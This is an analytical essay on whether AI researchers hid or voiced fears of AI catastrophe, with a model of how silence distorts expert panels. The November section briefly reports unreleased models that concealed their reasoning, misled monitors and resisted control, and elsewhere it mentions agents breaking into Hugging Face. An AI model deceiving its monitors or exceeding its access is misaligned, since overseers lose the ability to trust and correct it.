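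The Center, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote in a short preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped to overcome this obstacle. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take these risks seriously. The Center was therefore trying to reduce both self-censorship and mistaken beliefs about what others thought.

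Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, made a stronger claim in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. He called the letter a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private. He also said that even people in AI commonly believed there were only a "handful of doomers", though many privately shared the worry. If he was right, the field was in pluralistic ignorance. He had presumably spoken to many of the signatories and was well placed to know their private fears, but he cited no measurement of researchers' guesses about one another's views. The NLP Community Metasurvey had measured such guesses a year earlier and found the average almost exactly right. Hendrycks may have had other parts of the field in mind, or he may have overestimated how much researchers misjudged one another.

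### How signing together lowers the cost

A researcher who warns of extinction on her own has to choose her words, and critics can criticize each one, whereas a signatory uses a sentence that Hinton has also signed. If the head of her company has signed it too, her manager can hardly punish her for doing the same. Anyone who wants to mock the statement has more famous signatories to target. All the names appear at once, so she doesn't have to go first.

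A promise to publish only with enough signatures can make a large difference in Granovetter's altered square, where one person riots and the other 99 wait for somebody else to join. Suppose an organiser approaches the same 100 people privately with a statement and promises to publish it only if at least 50 of them sign. Anyone willing to act alongside 49 others can sign safely, because her name will be published only if at least 49 others appear with it. Exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or lower, so the organiser gets enough names and publishes. The person who needed to see 50 others then signs, followed by the person who needed 51, and so on until all 100 have signed without anyone becoming braver or more worried.

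Staff at Google and OpenAI made a similar argument in an open letter about military AI. They accused US officials of pressuring each company by making it fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*.

The 2023 statement was only 22 words long because, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. A list of remedies would have given each of them another reason to refuse. But people with very different estimates of the risk could sign such a broad statement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% might think that a one-in-a-thousand risk to everybody deserves priority, and someone who puts it at 90% would certainly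 think so. Daniel could learn from the list of signatories that serious people are worried, but not how worried they are.

He also couldn't learn what share of AI researchers agreed with the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes a coalition that also included philosophers, lawyers, economists and physicists. The Center was looking for people who agreed, so it had no reason to count those who didn't.

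### Pacing the Frontier

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described it. Members of the public could sign too, so the total is poor evidence of what researchers thought.

In Pacing the Frontier, a petition published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 2 August the total had risen to 1,324,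 according to the blogger Simon Willison, and the number from OpenAI eventually reached 394.

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list of signatories made on the day the list came out. Signatories could ask the organisers to withhold their names, and almost a quarter did.

| Employer | Signatories at launch | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
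| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Signing anonymously suggests that a person expects some harm from being identified. OpenAI's staff probably had little to fear, since Sam Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company helped shape the petition's language. Google's staff were about twice as likely to withhold their names, so they may have felt less safe. But people's fear of their employer can't be the whole explanation, because 128 people at Anthropic stayed anonymous even though their chief executive had signed. They may have been worried about future employers or strangers online, or just disliked publicity.

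Like the 2023 list, this one is not a random sample. It includes recruiters, sales staff and a content producer as well as researchers. Google employs many times more people than Anthropic but supplied about a third as many names. A smaller share of Google's employees work on AI, and the petition may have reached fewer of those who do. Google's employees may also be less worried on average, since Anthropic attracts people who already take the danger seriously. Signature counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

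Signatories did not have to expect a catastrophe, either. Seventy of them added public comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather somebody planned it properly than improvised in a crisis. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. The 6% who commented probably feel more strongly than the rest, so even this range of views may make the signatories look more alarmed than they were.

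### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

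Coxon also accused others of self-censorship. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". He had worked at both companies and could have heard such remarks himself. But he named nobody, so no one can compare their private remarks with what they told reporters.

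He had already signed Pacing the Frontier, and so had four colleagues and competitors who spoke up within days of his post. All of them had signed under their own names, and most now said something much blunter than the petition:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon that people there really believed AI could kill everyone, and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade.
- Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones.
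- Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down.
- Andreas Kirsch, then still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all", according to The Irish Times, through near-term risks, long-term risks or both.

These five people moved from a mild joint statement to blunt individual ones, as the threshold model would predict. However, Steele's remark is about what companies should do, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still make it.

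Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That makes it hard to dismiss his post as marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

In a BBC interview a few days later, Coxon said that some colleagues were so frightened they were thinking about buying rural property. If he is right, this is better evidence of sincere fear than a post on X, because people don't plan a move for show. But his account is second-hand, and thinking about buying property takes no commitment. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded by comparing asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. This is an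 objection to Coxon's forecast, but he could report his colleagues' fears accurately without being an expert on extinction risk.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. She suggested that people who stayed in their jobs should ask how to use the influence this gave them. Two employees told the New York Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

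Some of the year's warnings came from the same people. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the twelve people Palisade Research interviewed, had also signed Pacing the Frontier under her own name, so the interviewees and the signatories are not separate groups.

### The November report on unreleased models

In November Axios, which had spoken to more than two dozen people, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release some of their newest models. According to IBTimes UK, the interviewees described internal models that had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that some employees debated whether to release the models or keep them for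 internal use, while others wanted to stop development.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when that was costly.

These sources were describing models that outsiders had not seen, whereas Hubinger was giving his opinion about the future. They may have been breaking confidentiality agreements, which would be a good reason to stay anonymous even if they weren't afraid. Their anonymity also makes the report harder to check, because readers can't ask an unnamed engineer which test went wrong the way they can ask Hubinger how he arrived at 10%.

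Several of the sources thought that executives underestimated how severe the risks were. That seems to contradict Marks, who said that concern rises with seniority. Both could be right if senior researchers are more worried than junior ones but the executives above them are not. Or executives may worry a great deal about superintelligence but little about the model they plan to sell next month. The staff may also be mistaking executives' public calm for their private opinion, as Ruth does with a colleague.

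### Old beliefs or new ones

The warnings of 2026 might have revealed what researchers had believed for years, or researchers might have become more worried after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

If researchers were revealing old beliefs, records from before July should already contain them, and warnings should cluster after somebody speaks out, even without fresh news about the models. If researchers had formed new beliefs, their private estimates should have risen after July, and people who had never hidden their views should have become more alarmed too.

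There is plenty of evidence that the worry predates the break-in. About half of those who answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, nineteen months earlier, gave extinction or a similar disaster a probability of at least 10%. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in the office in mid-2023 when the company got its first promising results with reasoning models. He says that he and a colleague spent it trying to accept that they would see machines smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert people to the significance of this. However, "significance" isn't quite the same as danger, and he is describing the night three years later.

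The timing of the September statements also suggests that the speakers already held these beliefs. Hubinger, Marks, Steele and Kirsch all spoke within days of Coxon, about two months after the break-in. If the break-in had convinced them, it would be odd for them all to have waited until the same week. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that fear of seeming alarmist had kept people quiet and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". As a campaigner, he benefits from the idea that insiders secretly agree with him, but the sequence of events fits his description. The timing isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had also just begun to release a much more powerful model, and its leaders had been warning about the pace of progress a few days before Coxon resigned.

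The best evidence for new beliefs comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week. "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", he said, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. His concern was already public, since he had published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover in April 2023. His statement therefore probably reflects a real change of mind about how soon the danger might arrive, rather than whether it exists.

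Several signatories of Pacing the Frontier described a similar change, though they cited the speed of progress rather than the break-in at Hugging Face. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google and still found the recent pace a shock. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were going much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Only one of the 70 comments mentioned the break-in, although the news was less than two weeks old when the petition appeared. In that comment, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

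Nine people told the New York Times reporters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the break-in to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was developing too quickly. But Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, thinks attitudes among the people he knows at laboratories began to shift earlier, in June, as they watched models become more persistent in internal tests. If his impression is right, the break-in sped up a change that had already started.

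Coxon's account includes both explanations. He said that incidents like the break-in had increased his concern, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". He didn't describe a moment when he learned something that changed his estimate. He seems to have been worried for some time, become more worried, and then found he could no longer do the job.

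People's memories may make the worry look older than it was, as they did after the revolutions Kuran studied. The Anthropic employee who called Coxon's message "what we've all been saying" wrote this after Coxon had become famous for saying it. Group chats are dated, so someone with access could look up what the same employees wrote in 2025, which would be much better evidence than their recollections.

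Repeating an anonymous survey would roughly separate the two explanations. Suppose that before July 50 out of 100 researchers privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 10 of them had said so publicly. By October, 60 hold that view privately and 35 have said so publicly. If nobody has become less worried, at most 10 of the 25 new speakers can be newly worried, so at least 15 already held the view before July. AI Impacts could supply the real private numbers by asking its December 2024 question again, but somebody would also have to count the researchers who had spoken publicly before and after.

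For now, I think the warnings mostly express old beliefs, though most of their urgency comes from new ones. Experts have been saying since at least 2023 that AI might kill everyone, but the claim that it might happen within a few years sounds new in 2026.

Neither explanation accounts for how much attention the warnings received. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023, but his warning reached more people. His post had more than 100 million views within days. Few people outside the field had noticed Hubinger's November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He hadn't been hiding his view, and he didn't need to change it for the public to hear about it the following September. Some of the apparent increase in candour therefore came from journalists and the public paying attention to people who had already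 been speaking openly.

Some of the earlier warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described insiders quitting and speaking out in February 2026, five months before the break-in, but one of its examples was Mrinank Sharma, whose warning was about much more than AI.

### An open secret that outsiders had already heard

When pluralistic ignorance ends, people in the group should be surprised by how many others agree with them. When an open secret comes out, only outsiders should be surprised.

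The September episode looks more like an open secret. The employee who wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" already knew that colleagues shared Coxon's view. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, an outsider, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he was shocked when people still working at Anthropic replied that Coxon was right. The resignation itself didn't especially strike him, because he remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

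An anonymous Anthropic employee had described the same gap in a comment on Pacing the Frontier. The employee wrote that politicians and other outsiders often suspect the claimed capabilities are marketing, and don't realise that insiders are debating whether AI will advance itself past human control "in two years or four".

But a group chat about AI safety mostly attracts people who care about AI safety. Concern can be an open secret among its members while pluralistic ignorance persists among their colleagues. An engineer outside the chat may still believe she is the only one who worries.

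Staff may also know their own company well but misjudge the others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the petition because it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different laboratories, and in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. Both comments imply that this knowledge did not yet exist. A petition that named people from several companies could help create it in a way that no company's internal chat could.

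"Secret" is also a strange word for a worry that chief executives had been describing to reporters. Ghaffary notes that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Outsiders who missed the worry had often heard executives state it quite plainly, but took the warnings for marketing. Daniel's mistake is different, because he misreads colleagues who say nothing.

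It also makes Coxon's charge against executives harder to assess. If Amodei softens his words for the press, it is hard to tell by how much, since his public estimate of 25% is well above the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum. But Amodei's number is the chance that AI goes really badly, which includes outcomes less severe than the one Hubinger was estimating, that AI kills everybody. Amodei's private estimate may also be higher than either number, and other executives may have been more guarded. Still, outsiders could already have learned from Amodei that people at the top were worried. Coxon and the petition gave them evidence that many ordinary employees took the danger seriously too, including people who wouldn't profit from saying so.

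Outsiders may now make the opposite mistake. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and someone new to the subject could easily conclude that nearly all AI researchers agree. But a quarter of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 1% or less. In September 2026, few reporters asked these researchers why they were staying in their jobs.

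## How hidden views distort expert assessments

Governments can't question every AI researcher, so they rely on expert assessments, in which panels summarise the evidence and the state of expert opinion. If a researcher has told nobody that she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, a panel can't take her opinion into account. A minister who reads its report may then think researchers are calmer than they are. The minister could instead come away too alarmed if worried researchers are keener than others to sit on panels.

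### From one opinion to a sentence in a report

Before Ruth can join an expert panel, somebody has to nominate her. Organisers choose people they have heard of, and if they know Ruth at all, it is for her work on training methods. If they look for specialists in catastrophic risk instead, the panel will probably be more worried than the field as a whole. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who know little about AI safety tend to be less concerned.

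Researchers at AI companies may be unable to take part in an expert assessment. Their employers may refuse permission, or the organisers may exclude them because of their financial interests. Excluding them removes many of the people who have seen the newest models, but if they do take part, their contracts limit what they can say. Sceptics may decline because they think the questions are slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective.

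A panel then needs something to cite, and Ruth's opinion isn't in any paper. People who read the arguments and weren't persuaded usually haven't published their opinions either, because few people write papers about dangers they don't believe in. Publication also takes time. AI Impacts published its latest survey 21 months after collecting the answers, and no panel could cite those answers until then, even though the respondents had hidden nothing.

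If Ruth gets onto the panel, she has to speak in front of people who may later review her papers or interview her for a job. She might arrive intending to say 10%, hear the first three speakers say 1%, and say 3%. On a panel of safety specialists, someone who intended to say 1% might give a higher number in the same way.

Finally, the members have to accept the wording. If one thinks a tenth of experts fear a catastrophe and another thinks half do, both can accept "some experts are concerned", which is true but gives the minister almost no information.

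### How much difference silence makes

Let *p* be the share of experts who are concerned. Let *a* be the rate at which concerned experts speak, and *b* the rate at which unconcerned experts speak, where "speaking" means getting an opinion all the way to the panel. The share of concern that the panel observes is

*p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)*

The top line counts the concerned experts the panel hears from, and the bottom line counts everyone it hears from.

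Suppose that 36 out of 100 experts are concerned. If half of the concerned experts and 90% of the others speak, the panel hears from 18 concerned experts and about 58 unconcerned ones, so 24% of the experts it hears from are concerned. If opinions stay the same but 90% of the concerned experts and only 30% of the others speak, the panel hears from about 32 concerned experts and 19 unconcerned ones, and the share rises to 63%.

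Silence doesn't bias the count if both groups are equally silent. When only 10% of each group speaks, the panel still sees 36% on average. The bias depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, and a panel that doesn't know the ratio can't calculate the true share of concerned experts. If the panel sees 24%, the true share is about 49% when unconcerned experts are three times as likely to speak, and just under 10% when concerned experts are three times as likely to speak.

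Small differences at several stages also multiply. Suppose half of all experts are concerned, and at each of the five stages a concerned expert is 10% less likely than an unconcerned one to get through. The panel will see 37% concern instead of 50%, even though the problem at any single stage would be hard to notice.

Preference falsification distorts an assessment more than silence does, because it removes a person from the count on one side and adds them to the other. Suppose 36 of 100 experts are concerned about catastrophic risk, and the other 64 all say they are not. If 18 of the concerned experts keep quiet, 22% of those who speak express concern. If those 18 instead claim to be unconcerned, the figure falls to 18%.

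The formula does not account for people without a settled view. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this describes most machine learning researchers, even though they will give a probability on a survey.

A good panel also considers arguments and experiments, not just how many experts hold each view. One person is enough to make an argument, and an experiment is equally informative however many experts find it frightening. The formula therefore applies most directly to what a panel writes about expert opinion. Self-censorship can still distort the rest of the report if the only person who knows about an experiment doesn't mention it.

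### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent assessment of this kind is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, published in February 2026. It is the second in a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed, about 30 of them as writers.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for choosing writers and advisers, which were written for the first edition. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to get the panel to agree. If it can't, he decides on the wording, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government planned to review these rules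 before later editions. Its notice about the series, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described them when officials updated it in July 2025.

Governments tend to nominate senior people. The UK government's list of panel members includes Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). People may rise to such posts partly by sounding measured, which could make a panel more cautious than the field. However, no one has published evidence of what these members privately think.

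Bengio's power to pick the writers and settle the wording could push the report the other way, because he has warned publicly about catastrophe since 2023. But not everyone he picked agrees with him. His senior advisers included Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his worry. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". Dietterich, whose opinion is missing from AI Impacts' survey, could give it directly to the report's writers.

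Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is either impossible or extremely costly. They write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

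Bengio and colleagues describe the two sides fairly but don't indicate how large each is. They cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but ten citations can't show how many experts hold either view. "Some" and "others" would be accurate whether 5% or 60% of the field took extinction seriously. The passage gives no count of experts that hidden views could have distorted.

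Other sections do give numbers, some from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalists. The section on loss of control contains no comparable estimate, perhaps because loss of control is hard to define precisely enough to score a forecast afterwards.

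Such forecasts can be too cautious even when experts report their real views. Experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, announced that models had nearly solved even its hardest tier. These experts had little reason to fear ridicule for predicting a higher score, so they probably just underestimated how fast AI would improve.

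Company staff took part mainly as reviewers, and none of the writers lists a developer of leading models as an employer. Eighteen companies reviewed the report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as did about 30 civil society organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept. The acknowledgements name the companies but not the people who commented for them. An employee who comments for OpenAI will probably give the company's view, and a colleague with greater concerns has no obvious way to add them. People who leave can comment for themselves. Miles Brundage, who had complained of limits on publishing at OpenAI, is named among the informal reviewers.

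Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their statement that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control describes the models of late 2025. They could not have considered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, or the warnings from company staff that followed.

None of this shows that hidden views distorted the report. To find out, someone would have to compare what contributors privately believed with what they said in meetings and what the successive drafts said. The comparison might show that the report understated contributors' concern, overstated it, or represented their views accurately.

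### What happened in climate science

Climate scientists have worked with large assessments for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, published its first in 1990, so researchers have had time to compare its predictions with what happened.

In 2007 the NASA climatologist James Hansen complained that "scientific reticence" was stopping his colleagues from communicating the threat of a large rise in sea level. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen 2007) argued that delay was dangerous because the climate system responds slowly, so later changes in sea level might be beyond anyone's control. Hansen accepted that caution has its merits, but "we may rue reticence", he wrote, "if it serves to lock in future disasters". BioEd Online reported at the time that his outspokenness had dismayed other scientists, who thought him impatient with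 the caution that science requires.

Hansen wanted leading scientists to form a panel, hear the evidence and quickly publish a plainly written report. But in *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) suspect that scientists hold back more in groups than they do alone, which is a reason to doubt that such a panel would help.

Brysse and colleagues reviewed several comparisons between the IPCC's predictions and later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3. Temperatures were in the upper part of the predicted range. The IPCC's first assessment, however, had predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. Overall, they found that the IPCC had more often predicted too little change than too much.

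"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" argues that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one and would sooner miss a real danger than raise a false alarm. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared that year (one did in 2011), and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

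The IPCC's 2007 assessment shows how a group can reach a mild conclusion without anyone lying. IPCC scientists knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than their models had simulated. They could have used the models with a warning, presented several rough estimates, or called their figure a probable minimum. They instead left out any future acceleration in ice flow and predicted a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

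Several authors told interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make at the time. They may be right, since the rough estimates had not yet been peer reviewed. A rule about what counts as good evidence can keep an alarming possibility out of a report even if every author discusses it freely.

There is less direct evidence that climate scientists hid what they thought. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses about future climate change "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed industry's abuse of Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 assessment. These are two people's recollections, and nobody recorded the private guesses at the time.

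Journalists have since surveyed IPCC authors about how much warming they expect. In 2021 the journal Nature wrote to 233 of them and received 92 anonymous replies. About six in ten respondents expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. In 2024, 77% of the 380 authors and editors who responded to the Guardian expected at least 2.5°C. Both temperatures are well above the limits that governments had agreed to aim for.

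However, these surveys don't show that the authors toned down their reports. How much the planet warms depends largely on what governments do about emissions, and the IPCC describes several possible futures without predicting which one governments will choose. An author can agree with an assessment and still expect politicians to fail to cut emissions. To detect self-censorship, a surveyor would have to ask about something the IPCC does predict, such as how far the sea will rise for a given amount of warming.

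### Where the climate comparison fails

Scientists could check the sea-level predictions against tide gauge and satellite data, but nobody can check an estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way. If ten years pass without one, someone who said 10% and someone who said 1% can both claim to have been right. We therefore can't tell whether AI assessments have erred on the side of least drama, even if the descriptions of reticence sound familiar.

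Climate scientists also agreed on far more than AI researchers do. Most accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet and argued about how much and how fast, while AI researchers disagree about whether machines will ever be able to cause a catastrophe. Mild wording about AI risk may therefore reflect real disagreement.

AI researchers also face different pressures from climate scientists. Conservative newspapers attacked NASA, but Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had similarly attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. AI researchers can face pressure from both sides, since a safety team or its funders may expect alarm. Many also work for the companies whose products they would be criticising, which is much less common in climate science, so they have a stronger reason to keep quiet than most climate scientists had.

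Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas Bengio can overrule a panel member who objects to a sentence in his report. A single cautious government therefore can't weaken the report, but the wording depends more on his own judgement.

One example from Brysse and colleagues transfers better to AI research. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or government cared about the answer. If scientists dislike dramatic explanations even without outside pressure, some AI researchers probably do too. But we can't tell from this dislike whether a particular explanation is correct.

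### The case that policy already exaggerates existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues, the University College London team that asked AI researchers for their greatest worry, think policy and the media already give existential risk too much prominence. They believe that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate, and that work on AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of harms already happening. In the formula's terms, *a* is larger than *b*. Of the researchers they surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

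Karanam, a member of the survey team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* for general readers. She contrasts years of headlines about AI "doomers" with the survey's results. Journalists seldom write about researchers who aren't worried, so the public may well hear less from those researchers.

O'Donovan and colleagues also expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. This is a reasonable caution against confident forecasts from executives and commentators. The expectation fits less well with the warnings of 2026, since many came from people who train or test the newest models, although someone can be very frightened and still unsure.

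In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who hold this view have little reason to fear superintelligence soon, and probably little interest in spending a year on a panel about it.

The International AI Safety Report partly supports their complaint. Its chapter on risks has eight parts, and loss of control takes up about 8 of its 52 pages. Crime, manipulation and jobs each have a part, which covers much of what the London respondents most often named. But the second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and drops four topics that the first edition covered: bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. In the London survey, 4.5% of answers named bias and 4.0% privacy, compared with 3.4% for existential risk.

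Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel, that cover broader concerns. They could add that the number of people who worry about a danger is a poor guide to how many pages it needs, since an unlikely disaster that would kill everyone may deserve more attention than a common nuisance. The London figures also count only each person's greatest worry.

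News coverage could overstate experts' concern while official panels understate it, because reporters look for dramatic quotations and committees look for sentences nobody will object to. A minister might get the impression from the news that 63% of experts are concerned and from an official panel that 24% are, when the true figure is 36%.

### What assessment panels could do differently

The easiest improvement would be to question panel members by the Delphi method before they meet. Each would anonymously send somebody outside the panel an estimate of the risk, the period it covers and the reasons for it, then revise it after reading the others' answers. The chair would then have to explain any mismatch between the private estimates and the draft report, such as a median of 10% when the draft called catastrophe "implausible", or a median of 0.1% when its tone was desperate.

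This would take each panel member perhaps an hour. Anonymity is hard to preserve among 30 people who know one another's arguments, so the person collecting the answers would need to paraphrase the reasons. The form should also allow "I have no settled view", or nobody will believe the numbers. The answers would describe the panel, not the whole field, but readers would still learn more from them than from the phrase "some experts".

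Members could also guess how many of the others are concerned and report whether they have stated their own view in a meeting or in public. The guesses would reveal any pluralistic ignorance within the panel, and the reports would give rough values for *a* and *b*. Suppose 12 of 30 members are privately concerned and 6 of them have said so, while 16 of the 18 unconcerned members have stated their view. Then 6 of the 22 people who have spoken, or 27%, expressed concern, when the true share is 40%. In a panel this small, two dishonest answers could change the result noticeably, and the statistical techniques that disguise individual answers need much larger groups.

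The existing rules call for transparency about contributors' interests. Organisers could extend this to anything that limits or rewards what a person says, including non-disparagement clauses, an employer's right to review publications, unvested shares, and grants that depend on the danger being serious. Readers would then know whose silence or alarm to treat with caution. However, contributors would still be bound by any restrictions they disclosed, and some of OpenAI's old agreements forbade people from even mentioning that the agreements existed. Organisers could therefore ask companies to waive such terms in writing for the panel's work before anyone joins.

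Footnotes for dissenters are useful, but a signed footnote won't help a member who is afraid to be seen dissenting. Unsigned footnotes would help her but would somewhat reduce accountability, because readers couldn't ask her to defend what she wrote.

To describe opinion in the whole field, a panel needs a survey that reaches people who wouldn't volunteer. AI Impacts criticises the London survey for getting usable answers from only 4% of the people it approached, compared with 15% in its own 2023 survey. It also objects that the London team discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and reported no attempt to measure how non-respondents differed from respondents. These criticisms are fair, but a 15% response rate still leaves out most of the field.

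A worst-case calculation shows how much non-response could affect a survey's result. Suppose that 51% of the researchers who reply are concerned about catastrophic risk. The share among everyone invited would be lowest if none of the non-respondents were concerned, and highest if all of them were.

| Share who reply | Lowest possible share concerned | Highest possible share concerned |
|---|---|---|
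| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 26% | 76% |
| 80% | 41% | 61% |

The extremes are very unlikely, but only a high response rate rules them out. A surveyor could choose 500 researchers at random, offer each of them $100 (at most $50,000 in total) and telephone those who don't answer. If 400 people replied, the result would probably be more reliable than one from 2,000 volunteers out of 20,000. Researchers at AI companies would still be hard to reach unless the companies gave an independent surveyor a list of their staff. Although random selection is a good way to measure opinion, the people who write the report need to know the subject, so they shouldn't be chosen at random.

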